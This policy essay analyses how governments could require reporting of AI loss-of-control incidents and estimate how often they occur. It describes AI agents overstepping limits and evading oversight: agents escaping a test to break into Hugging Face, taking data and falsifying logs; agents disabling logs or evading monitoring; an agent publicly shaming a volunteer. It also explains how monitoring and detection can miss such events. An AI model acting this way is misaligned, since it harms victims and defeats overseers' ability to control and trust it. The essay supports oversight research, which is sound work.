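LawAI recommends that California require developers to maintain "reasonable incident detection procedures", so that they cannot benefit from deliberately failing to notice incidents. In the RubyGems case, outside researchers identified OpenAI's agents four months after the attack. Under that requirement, a regulator could have asked what monitoring OpenAI had in place in May, even if nobody there knew about the attack.

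Much would depend on what "reasonable" means, since a company could buy monitoring software and set it to raise an alarm only in extreme cases. An auditor could test for this by secretly adding 20 invented incidents to the company's transcripts and counting how many its staff reported. If they reported 18, the procedures probably work well for incidents of that kind, but if they reported three, the company's low number of filings would be weak evidence that it had few incidents.

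Developers also need to keep the evidence, and LawAI suggests preserving it for five years after an incident. GovAI wants rules on which data developers must keep and more reliable ways of tracing an agent to the company running it. Better tracing would make a victim more likely to identify the developer, which would raise q.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a bond-like financial incentive. Developers would pay money in at the start and gradually get it back if they took part in good faith. A developer that had paid in $100 million and recovered $30 million would risk losing the remaining $70 million if it hid an incident. The scheme would be less effective against a developer that never looked for incidents, because someone would have to show that it had stayed ignorant in bad faith.

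### Reports from employees and victims

The official summary of SB 53 from the Governor of California (2025) describes a way for companies and members of the public to report potential critical safety incidents. Hugging Face could have used it on 16 July, before OpenAI came forward. The FRONTIER Act bill would create a similar channel, but Commerce would have to review every report from a developer, while it could choose whether to review those from the public. A report from a company under attack deserves the same attention as one from a developer, though optional review makes sense if thousands of people send minor complaints about chatbots.

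Employees can see much more than victims can, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law relies on them too heavily. The paper says the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on whistleblowers, the press and the suspicions of California's Attorney General.

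Whistleblowers can also report only what they recognise as important. The OpenAI team that saw agents using the internet without permission in May 2026 may not have considered it a danger to public safety. An employee in that position would need a way to report strange events without having to allege that anyone had broken the law. Moran's bill has no reporting channel for employees or the public and does not protect whistleblowers.

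### Keeping reports out of court

Moran's bill tries to reduce the legal risk of reporting. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital's network, and the developer's report admitted that a manager had switched off the monitoring software to save money, neither the hospital nor a prosecutor could use the report in a case against the developer. Nor could they use a memo that staff wrote solely to prepare the report. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

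The U.S. House of Representatives text makes three exceptions:

- agencies may use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety;
- Commerce may use a report to decide whether the developer has met its reporting duty;
- the developer remains liable for the incident itself if someone can prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

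The hospital could therefore still sue using the developer's original logs, or call the manager to testify.

Critics can reasonably object that this would shield wrongdoers. The hospital might never ask for the right logs, because it would not know that anyone had switched off the monitoring. It could not learn this from the report either, since the bill exempts reports from disclosure under federal, state and local law. The bill is also unclear on whether evidence is "independent" if a prosecutor finds it through a lead in the report.

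The bill's ban on using reports "to regulate" could also be a problem. If five developers reported that agents had escaped through the same kind of flaw, Commerce might want to require all five to fix it. The exception for preventing risks probably allows this, but a developer could argue that a binding rule counts as regulation.

The best argument for the shield is that developers would not file many reports without it, and the hospital would then be no better off. This is persuasive for an incident that would otherwise have stayed secret, but much weaker if the victim has already discovered the attack, because the developer then gets protection for confirming what others know. Congress could limit the shield to incidents that a developer reports before anyone else does, exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, and require the developer to notify the victim.

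The reporting section of the proposed FRONTIER Act has no comparable protection. It would keep reports confidential, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them and could sue a developer that breached its reporting duties. In Europe, the Code of Practice says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office go further and promise to treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, responding first with monitoring and only later with sanctions.

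Using the same incident reporting system to punish and to learn creates a conflict, since people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined nine American industries and found that systems rarely have both aims, because the two usually call for opposite designs. It suggests that a government with both aims may need separate systems.

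### Aviation's confidential reports

The best-known system for learning without punishment is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers voluntarily send it about 100,000 reports of near misses and mistakes a year. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so the reports go to an agency that cannot punish the people who send them. NASA publishes anonymised versions of the reports.

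A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty such as a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots therefore have a reason to report even if they think nobody noticed, because the report can protect them if somebody did.

Aviation also has a separate, compulsory system through which pilots and controllers report near collisions in the air, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues. The FAA has at least eight further voluntary programmes for particular groups, such as flight attendants and technicians.

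Having several groups report incidents makes the record more complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's database. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of its reports and added details to another 7% that came from other sources.

### Medicine's adverse-event reports

Drug safety reporting grew out of disasters. In 1937, more than 100 people died after taking a medicine sold without safety tests, and the next year Congress passed a law requiring evidence of safety before sale. Since 1962, drug companies have also had to report harmful reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

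Manufacturers must still report, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. The FDA's database now receives about two million reports a year, and anyone can search it. A report does not show that the drug caused the harm, because a patient who has a heart attack after taking a pill might have had one anyway.

Most drug side effects are never reported, despite the large volume of reports. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Gailmard and colleagues note that voluntary systems can miss many events even when they protect reporters from liability.

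Wildlife strikes are reported more often than drug reactions (91% against about 6%), probably more because they are easier to recognise than because the people reporting them are more honest. A bird leaves a dent that mechanics can see, while a side effect can look like an ordinary illness. AI incidents include both kinds. An agent that attacks another company may set off that company's alarms, but one that evades monitoring inside its developer's systems may leave nothing for outsiders to find.

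### What does not carry over to AI

Aviation and medicine collect information from many people with different interests. If two aircraft nearly collide, two crews and a controller may know about it, so a pilot who doesn't report it runs the risk that the others will. But a handful of companies hold nearly all the information about incidents involving unreleased AI models, so if one of them stays silent, there may be nobody else who can report the incident.

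Removing names from reports also protects AI developers much less than it protects pilots. Readers of an anonymous report about a missed radio call could not pick out one pilot among hundreds of thousands. But if an anonymous report described 1,200 agents escaping from a cybersecurity test, people in the industry would quickly know whose agents they were.

The protection of individuals carries over best to AI. Like pilots, engineers at AI companies see mistakes first-hand and may fear the consequences of admitting them. A body without enforcement powers could take confidential reports from engineers, while their companies would still be required to report. The FRONTIER Act bill would send reports to the same Commerce official who licenses the organisations that assess developers, so the body taking confidential reports would need to be separate.

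In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase favour combining compulsory and voluntary reporting. Gailmard and colleagues also favour this, and would begin by requiring reports only for a short list of severe events, leaving lesser ones to voluntary reporting. That would keep the workload manageable, but developers may report very few of the lesser events that only they can see.

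With so few companies reporting, regulators will also have to learn more from each incident. The FDA can look for a pattern among thousands of reports about one drug, but an office that receives ten reports a year about AI agents needs to find out what happened in each case, as aviation investigators do after a crash.

### Powers to investigate and to share

GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU does not require such investigations. LawAI found nothing in California's SB 53 that lets the state's Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The office might therefore receive a one-paragraph report that an agent escaped from its sandbox and have no power under that law to require an explanation of how it happened.

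Moran's bill would let Commerce subpoena records and testimony relevant to whether a developer had complied with the reporting law. Commerce could use a subpoena to establish that a company filed its report three weeks late. It is less clear that Commerce could use one to find out why the company's sandbox failed, unless the company had left that out of its report.

Investigators' findings help most if they reach other developers in time. California may share incident reports with the federal government but not with other developers exposed to the same failure, and the state legislature exempted the reports from its public records law. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a private agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised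 access to models, and dangerous capabilities, but details of how members use it are unclear.

Cybersecurity offers a more public model. Gailmard and colleagues report that a federal pilot programme launched in 2022 warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems. The warnings led organisations to fix more than three million of these weaknesses. An AI regulator could send similar warnings without naming the company that had the incident.

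### Executive Order N-9-26 and the proposed changes to SB 53

California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September in response to the year's incidents. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories, having outsiders check developers' filings, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that Newsom was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

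The order also asked for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. A definition based on recent events is likely to cover another incident like the Hugging Face breach, but it may miss a serious incident of a different kind.

LawAI published a detailed set of amendments in response to the order. Its first priority is to replace judgements about risk with events that staff can observe. A developer would have to report any of the following, whether or not harm resulted:

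- unauthorised access to, or alteration or copying of, the weights of an unreleased model;
- a model getting round its developer's controls;
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model;
- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it.

A developer would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to, if it did so within one of the law's categories of catastrophic risk or through automated AI research. The threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion would no longer apply to reports of actual harm.

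The Hugging Face breach would meet at least two of these triggers. But the trigger for getting round controls might be too broad. If a company's agents carried out ten million tasks a day and bypassed a minor permission in one of every 100,000, the company would have to report 100 incidents a day. California could ask for individual reports only when an agent reached systems outside its assigned task, and for quarterly totals of the rest.

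LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and anything else they believe is important for public safety, public health or national security. It argues that this category can be broad without creating legal uncertainty, because it depends on the developer's own opinion. For the same reason, the requirement would be hard to enforce against a developer that claimed to find nothing important, unless internal messages showed otherwise.

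Another amendment, proposed by LawAI, would base the duty to report on the developer instead of the model. SB 53 covers only incidents involving models above its computing threshold, which the internal model in the Hugging Face breach may not have passed. Under the amendment, a company that qualified as a frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including smaller ones and those still in training. The law would still not cover a company that had never trained a model above the threshold, even if its models were just as capable.

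The remaining proposals would give the Office of Emergency Services more power. It could add new kinds of incident by regulation, as the Commerce Secretary could under Moran's bill. It could compel testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and publish its findings. Developers would send it quarterly reports on each type of catastrophic risk, and an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the last reported level. The office could share all these reports with the federal government and other states that kept them equally confidential, and could privately warn other developers with the same weakness.

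### California's recommendations of November 2026

The Government Operations Agency released its recommendations on 18 November, two days after the deadline. It proposed expanding incident reporting, though the governor's announcement does not give a new definition of a critical safety incident. It also recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and allow officials to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Under another proposal, the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

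*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. But the report presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and warns that acting too early could entrench rules that do not work. Wider incident reporting fits that approach better than a cap on self-improvement does, because it would produce evidence even if the state's other plans proved unsound.

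The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). La (2026) writes in *Is one death from AI too many?* that state lawmakers plan to take up AI in 2027, and that their proposals include making companies report when they lose control of AI agents. Until lawmakers change SB 53, a California developer whose agents break into another company can have 15 days to report it, or no duty to report it.

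## Estimating the frequency of rare severe incidents

Even if developers reported every incident, regulators would have only a count. S. 2938 calls for a likelihood, so someone would have to estimate from a few reports how often severe incidents happen. Other fields have methods for this, and several would work for AI, but they depend on information that nobody yet collects systematically.

### Rates and exposure

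If AI agents break into other organisations' systems 12 times in a year, the rate of break-ins depends on how many hours the agents ran. It is one every 83,000 hours if they ran for a million agent-hours in total, and one every 83 million hours if they ran for a billion. A company that ran 1,000 agents around the clock would expect about 105 break-ins a year at the higher rate and about one every ten years at the lower.

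A count as small as 12 also varies a lot by chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 21, so a rise to 18 the next year might not reflect a change in the underlying rate.

AI companies do not publish their agent-hours, so outsiders have to estimate exposure from other figures. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI and how often that use does harm. They first specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. For loss of control, one could ask how many of the agents that developers test with internet access enter an outside system without permission each quarter.

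Their main example is Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They combined estimates of user numbers with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. By their estimate, such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, grew by a factor of 1.7, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but fell from 60% to 33% of the total.

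The weakness in both figures is that they rest largely on one company's data, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every company's chatbots. They calculated the harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of poor responses that OpenAI had reported, so the improvement in the rate restates OpenAI's own figure. After allowing roughly for errors, they estimated only a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per conversation was falling.

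Exposure is even harder to estimate for weaponisation. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks because attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attacks go unreported.

### What quiet years can rule out

Three years without an AI catastrophe does not rule out a high rate of catastrophes. The rule of three, applied to years instead of tests, gives a 95% upper bound of one catastrophe a year. If the true rate were one every two years, there would still be about a 22% chance of seeing none in three years.

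This bound assumes that the rate stays constant, which is unlikely if people use AI more every year. If use triples annually, three years contain 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 units of exposure, and the upper bound is 3/13, or 0.23 catastrophes per unit. The fourth year alone contains 27 units, so the bound for that year is about six catastrophes, without accounting for the fact that the models will have changed.

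A best estimate requires a further assumption, because dividing zero catastrophes by three years gives a rate of zero, which few people would accept as the risk. Bayesian statistics combines the data with a prior judgement about which rates are plausible. Two standard starting assumptions give estimates of 0.17 and 0.33 catastrophes a year from the same three years without one, and we cannot tell from the data which assumption is better.

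Even after a first catastrophe, the rate of such events would remain highly uncertain. If one occurred in three years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from one every 120 years to nearly two a year.

### Estimating missing reports from overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many incidents nobody reported. If one list has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 appear on both, the second list has caught 12/40, or 30%, of the incidents on the first. If it catches 30% of all incidents, its own 30 entries imply a total of 100:

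total ≈ 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different incidents between them, so if the total is 100, 42 are missing from both. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the estimated total to about 97, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 129.

The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Famous cases violate this assumption. If ten of the 12 shared incidents were so well known that any list would include them, the lists would have 30 and 20 obscure incidents, with only two in common. That would imply 300 obscure incidents, or 310 incidents in total. An estimate based on two matches is very imprecise, but it shows that the original estimate of 100 could be far too low. The estimate will instead be too high if one list covers mainly American incidents and the other mainly Chinese ones, because few incidents will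 appear on both.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method against a known count. The study replayed AI agents' recorded actions on a system whose logging software crashed and restarted, while a separate ledger kept the full count. The estimate was based on comparing the logs with a record of the system's final state. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs (97%). The study excluded another 23 runs because of integrity problems, and counting all of them as failures would lower the success rate to 90%.

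Without the record of the system's final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The test crashed the software behind both logs at the same time, so the logs tended to miss the same actions. A second list is therefore useful only if it comes from a different kind of source, and this matters more than the number of lists.

The estimate can also fail without any visible sign. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that could not be detected from the final state. The interval then contained the true value only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. In another simulation, matching records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier cut this rate from 95% to 40%.

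Incident lists have similar matching problems. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public list, and found that their data fields differ. AIAAIC also accepts "controversies", so some of its entries have no counterpart in the AI Incident Database. If a researcher missed three of the 12 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133.

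Severe events are usually easier to find than minor ones, which can distort a single estimate covering both. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used overlapping records to estimate deaths at sea. The records included about 53–72% of fatal incidents but 62–81% of deaths, because larger incidents were more likely to be recorded. A regulator could estimate minor and severe AI incidents separately if it had enough of each.

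For AI break-ins, the best pair of lists might be developers' confidential reports and victims' reports to a cybersecurity agency. Developers and victims detect intrusions in different ways, so they are less likely to miss the same ones.

### Counting precursors

A third approach is to count the failures that could lead to a disaster and multiply by the chance that each one does. If models make 20 serious escapes from their test environments a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster, the expected rate is 0.02 disasters a year, or one every 50 years. If the chance is 1 in 100, the rate is 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

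The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used this approach since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor Program. When something goes wrong at a reactor, such as a backup generator failing, the commission's analysts calculate how likely damage to the core was, given what had already failed. They class the event as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000.

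Giving each event its own probability matters because one bad event can outweigh many small ones. Of the 20 escapes, 17 might each have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, two a 1 in 1,000 chance and one a 1 in 50 chance. The expected total is 0.0017 + 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.0237 disasters a year, and the worst escape accounts for 84% of it. A regulator would learn more by investigating that escape than by finding five additional minor ones.

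The probabilities are also much less certain than the count. Chance variation in a count of 20 gives a 95% interval of about 12 to 31, which changes the answer by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, but the estimated chance of disaster could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Where the probabilities could come from

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance that an incident will become a severe accident by multiplying the failure rates of the remaining safeguards, using records from many similar pumps and valves. An analyst could similarly divide an AI escape into steps. If one escaped agent in ten looks for outside targets, one in 20 of those gets into a critical system, and people fail to stop one in five of those in time, the chance that an escape ends in disaster is 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/5, or 1 in 1,000. But the steps may not be independent. If any agent skilled enough to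 enter the critical system could also prevent people from stopping it, the last factor becomes 1 and the chance rises to 1 in 200.

Developers could estimate some of these numbers by simulation. A developer could copy the agent and its surroundings at the moment of escape, replay the episode 10,000 times against imitation targets, and count the runs that end in serious harm. Järviniemi and colleagues' re-creation of the Mythos 5 attack shows that such replays are possible. The result would still depend on how realistic the targets were and whether the model behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

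Researchers could also use past incidents to estimate how often one stage of an incident leads to the next. If 1,000 agents left their sandboxes over several years, 50 of them entered outside systems and two of those did more than $10 million of damage, then one escape in 500 led to a costly incident. Researchers could not use these records to calculate how often a $10 million incident becomes a catastrophe, because the records would contain no catastrophes.

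The last step therefore has to rely on expert judgement. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the experts' plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude. A range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, for example, would be too wide. This is a sensible rule for published statistics, but a government may still have to decide how much to spend on preparing for the event.

### Whether minor events predict major ones

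Safety specialists have long disagreed about how much can be learned about large accidents from small ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many managers concluded that preventing small accidents would reduce the number of large ones in proportion.

Critics reply that large accidents often have different causes from small ones. In 2005 a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed with flammable liquid, causing an explosion that killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates at its American refineries for evidence that their processes were safe. Injuries such as slips and cuts had little to do with the risk of an overflow.

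Yet small events have also given clear warnings. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence caused the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

Both cases fit the narrower claim that a minor event helps to predict a major one if the first could be a step towards the second. An agent that gets round a network barrier during a test has completed one of the steps needed to attack a power company, whereas a chatbot that uses the wrong tone has not. S. 2938 could count both as loss of control, but a total that combined them would be a poor indicator of catastrophic risk.

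Precursor counts are harder to interpret for AI than for pumps and valves, because a more capable model might make fewer clumsy attempts to evade its controls and hide the rest better. The count could then fall even as the danger increased. Regulators would need to check whether detection had changed before treating a lower count as evidence that the risk had fallen.

Precursors can also guide preparations without an estimate of probability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five warning levels, starting at Level 0, where there are no signs of loss of control anywhere. At Level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. A government could use such levels to decide when to put an emergency team on standby, but not to estimate how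 often it will need the team.

### What the public databases count

Volunteers submit news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review them. The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. By mid-2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, it had 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so the count depends partly on what a fairly small group of people reads.

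The database added 108 new incident numbers in the three months to January 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), and 148 from May to July, according to Atherton's later roundup. This 37% rise could reflect more incidents, more press coverage or more work by contributors.

The editors also group related events. Incident 1604, the Hugging Face breach, is one entry with 12 reports. Its notes cover events from early July to late September, including the agents' creation of nearly a million shortened web links, and its date of 11 July is inferred. If a later incident has the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one, the editors list it as a "variant" of the earlier incident instead of a new one. This avoids clutter, but frequency estimates based on the number of entries would miss the repeated incidents.

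The OECD's monitor is much larger because software collects its entries. In November 2026, OECD's *AIM* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event an incident, a hazard or unrelated. If the individual articles point to a different label from the event summary, the event gets the most common label among the articles.

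The methodology page gives two figures for the monitor's daily output, about 10 entries in one place and 30 in another. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in mid-2026, and growth since then fits the higher figure better. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is relabelling older entries to match, so the totals for past years may change.

The OECD's broad hazard category also includes general news. Entries from 9 and 10 November 2026 include Norway's limits on new data centres and a forecast that Germany might lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. The monitor classed Australia's announcement of an AI regulator as an incident because it followed a June breach of a government website. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later news about the event can become a new entry.

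Counting entries can also understate the number of cases, which is just as serious a problem. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records a study of nearly 700 cases as a single incident. An analyst who counted entries would give all of those cases together the same weight as one in which Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered.

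Cleaning the data can greatly change incident counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### How news coverage distorts the count

An incident reaches these databases only if someone detects it, recognises that AI was involved, keeps a record and tells a reporter or other source. The story must then be picked up and judged to fit the database's criteria. If 70% of incidents passed each of these six stages, about 12% would reach the database. If 80% passed each stage, about 26% would, and the count would more than double without any change in the number of incidents.

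Mengesha and colleagues consider sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers the most likely to be reported. They say a credit-scoring system that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make the news. Many control failures also make dull news stories. If an agent disables a log inside a software company and nobody gets hurt, journalists may never hear about it.

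A stable bias largely cancels out when measuring a trend, as it does when testers compare two models, but a famous incident can change the bias. After the Hugging Face breach, reporters had more reason to look for escaped agents, and companies to search their own records. Parekh (2026) cites an Axios report that by September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Few of these may have been serious, but they far outnumber the incidents in any public database.

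### Counting incidents from open sources

Researchers can also look for incidents that never reach the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for evidence that AI systems had deceived people or pursued goals their users did not want. They collected posts with screenshots or links to conversations from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, then reduced them in stages:

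| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates and removing experiments | 698 |

A score of 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence and that a mundane explanation was less plausible. Two human reviewers scored a sample of 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the full set, and its agreement with the reviewers' consensus was 0.77.

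Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would cut the total from 698 incidents to 182, because 516 scored exactly 5. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that highest-scoring case, an agent offered code to a widely used software project and, after a volunteer rejected it, published a blog post shaming him.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 at the start of the study to 319 at the end, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. But the comparison does not account for growth in agent use. If people ran agents five times as much in the last month as in the first, the number of incidents per hour of use would have stayed about the same.

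Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the behaviour a precursor to more serious scheming. Their data show that it happens outside laboratories, but not how often it leads to anything worse. They also found that the AI Incident Database contains too few such cases, as one would expect from a collection built mainly on news.

The work continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) says the observatory found more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. For July to be a record, it must have exceeded the 319 incidents in the month to 12 March, unless the observatory had changed how it counts.

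In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues assessed 12 kinds of public or partly public evidence of loss of control, drawing on interviews with 14 specialists. They rated users' transcripts highly for feasibility and value. Network traffic from agents to the companies that run the models was also valuable but harder to obtain. They considered round-the-clock activity weak evidence because ordinary programs can also produce it.

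They do not think open sources alone can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Much of the best evidence is in companies' private logs, and an agent that runs entirely on its owner's computer leaves little for outsiders to find. But transcripts and network data come from different sources, so they might provide the independent lists needed to estimate how many incidents are missing.

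### A record that would support these estimates

Most of these problems are easier to solve when someone first records an incident than years later. The table shows a possible form, filled in for the Hugging Face breach.

| Field | What the developer would enter | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Event codes | Every observable act that applies, such as "left the test environment", "entered an outside system" or "falsified a log" | All three |
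| Severity | Deaths, injuries, financial loss and disruption, as separate figures | No deaths or injuries; agents took private data and login details |
| How people regained control | The agent obeyed an order, an operator cut its access, an outsider blocked it, or nobody has regained control | Hugging Face blocked the intrusion, and OpenAI stopped the test runs |
| Times | When the event began, when someone noticed it and when it ended | The intrusion began around 11 July, and OpenAI started stopping the runs on 19 July |
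| Model and setting | The exact version, its safeguards, and whether it was in a test, internal use or public use | An internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test with some safeguards off |
| Exposure | Agent-hours for that model in that setting during the quarter | Unpublished |
| Who detected it | Everyone who noticed it independently | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| Links | A shared number for events with the same root cause, and the number of agents involved | One event, with 700 attacking agents |

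Event codes should describe what a log or a witness can show. "Reported running a check that it had not run" is a usable code, while "scheming" requires coders to judge the system's purpose. Coders will still disagree sometimes, so two people should code a sample of records separately and publish how often they agree. Language models could help with a large backlog. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers on records from the AI Incident Database.

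With severity in separate figures, anyone who wanted a combined score, such as one on the Apollo scale, could calculate it later.

The detection field should list everyone who noticed the incident independently, because estimating frequency from overlapping lists requires knowing which incidents both the developer and the victim found. This field would also help reveal weak monitoring. If victims found eight of a company's ten incidents before the company did, many others are probably missing from its own records.

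Developers should report their exposure, such as the number of hours their agents run, every quarter, including quarters without incidents. If one company has four incidents in 2 million agent-hours and another has one in 100,000, the second has fewer incidents but five times the rate. One incident is too few to prove that the second company's agents are more dangerous, but it would give the regulator a reason to examine them. If companies regard their agent-hours as a trade secret, the regulator could keep the hours confidential and publish only the rates.

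The codes also have to remain usable when legal definitions change. Suppose a state counts only escapes that cause injury in 2027 and records 12, then counts every escape in 2028 and records 90. Incidents would appear to have risen more than sevenfold. If officials had coded every escape in 2027, including those that caused no injury, they could apply the new definition to that year's records. They might find 80 escapes, which would make the real increase 12.5%.

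For this to work, the agency should add new codes rather than change the meaning of existing ones or reuse retired ones. It should store each legal definition as a rule for selecting records, with a version number and date. The AI Incident Database suggests using language models to reclassify old records when categories change, which could make existing collections easier to compare. But reclassification cannot recover unrecorded facts, so developers would need to record harmless escapes from the start, even in a state that does not yet count them.
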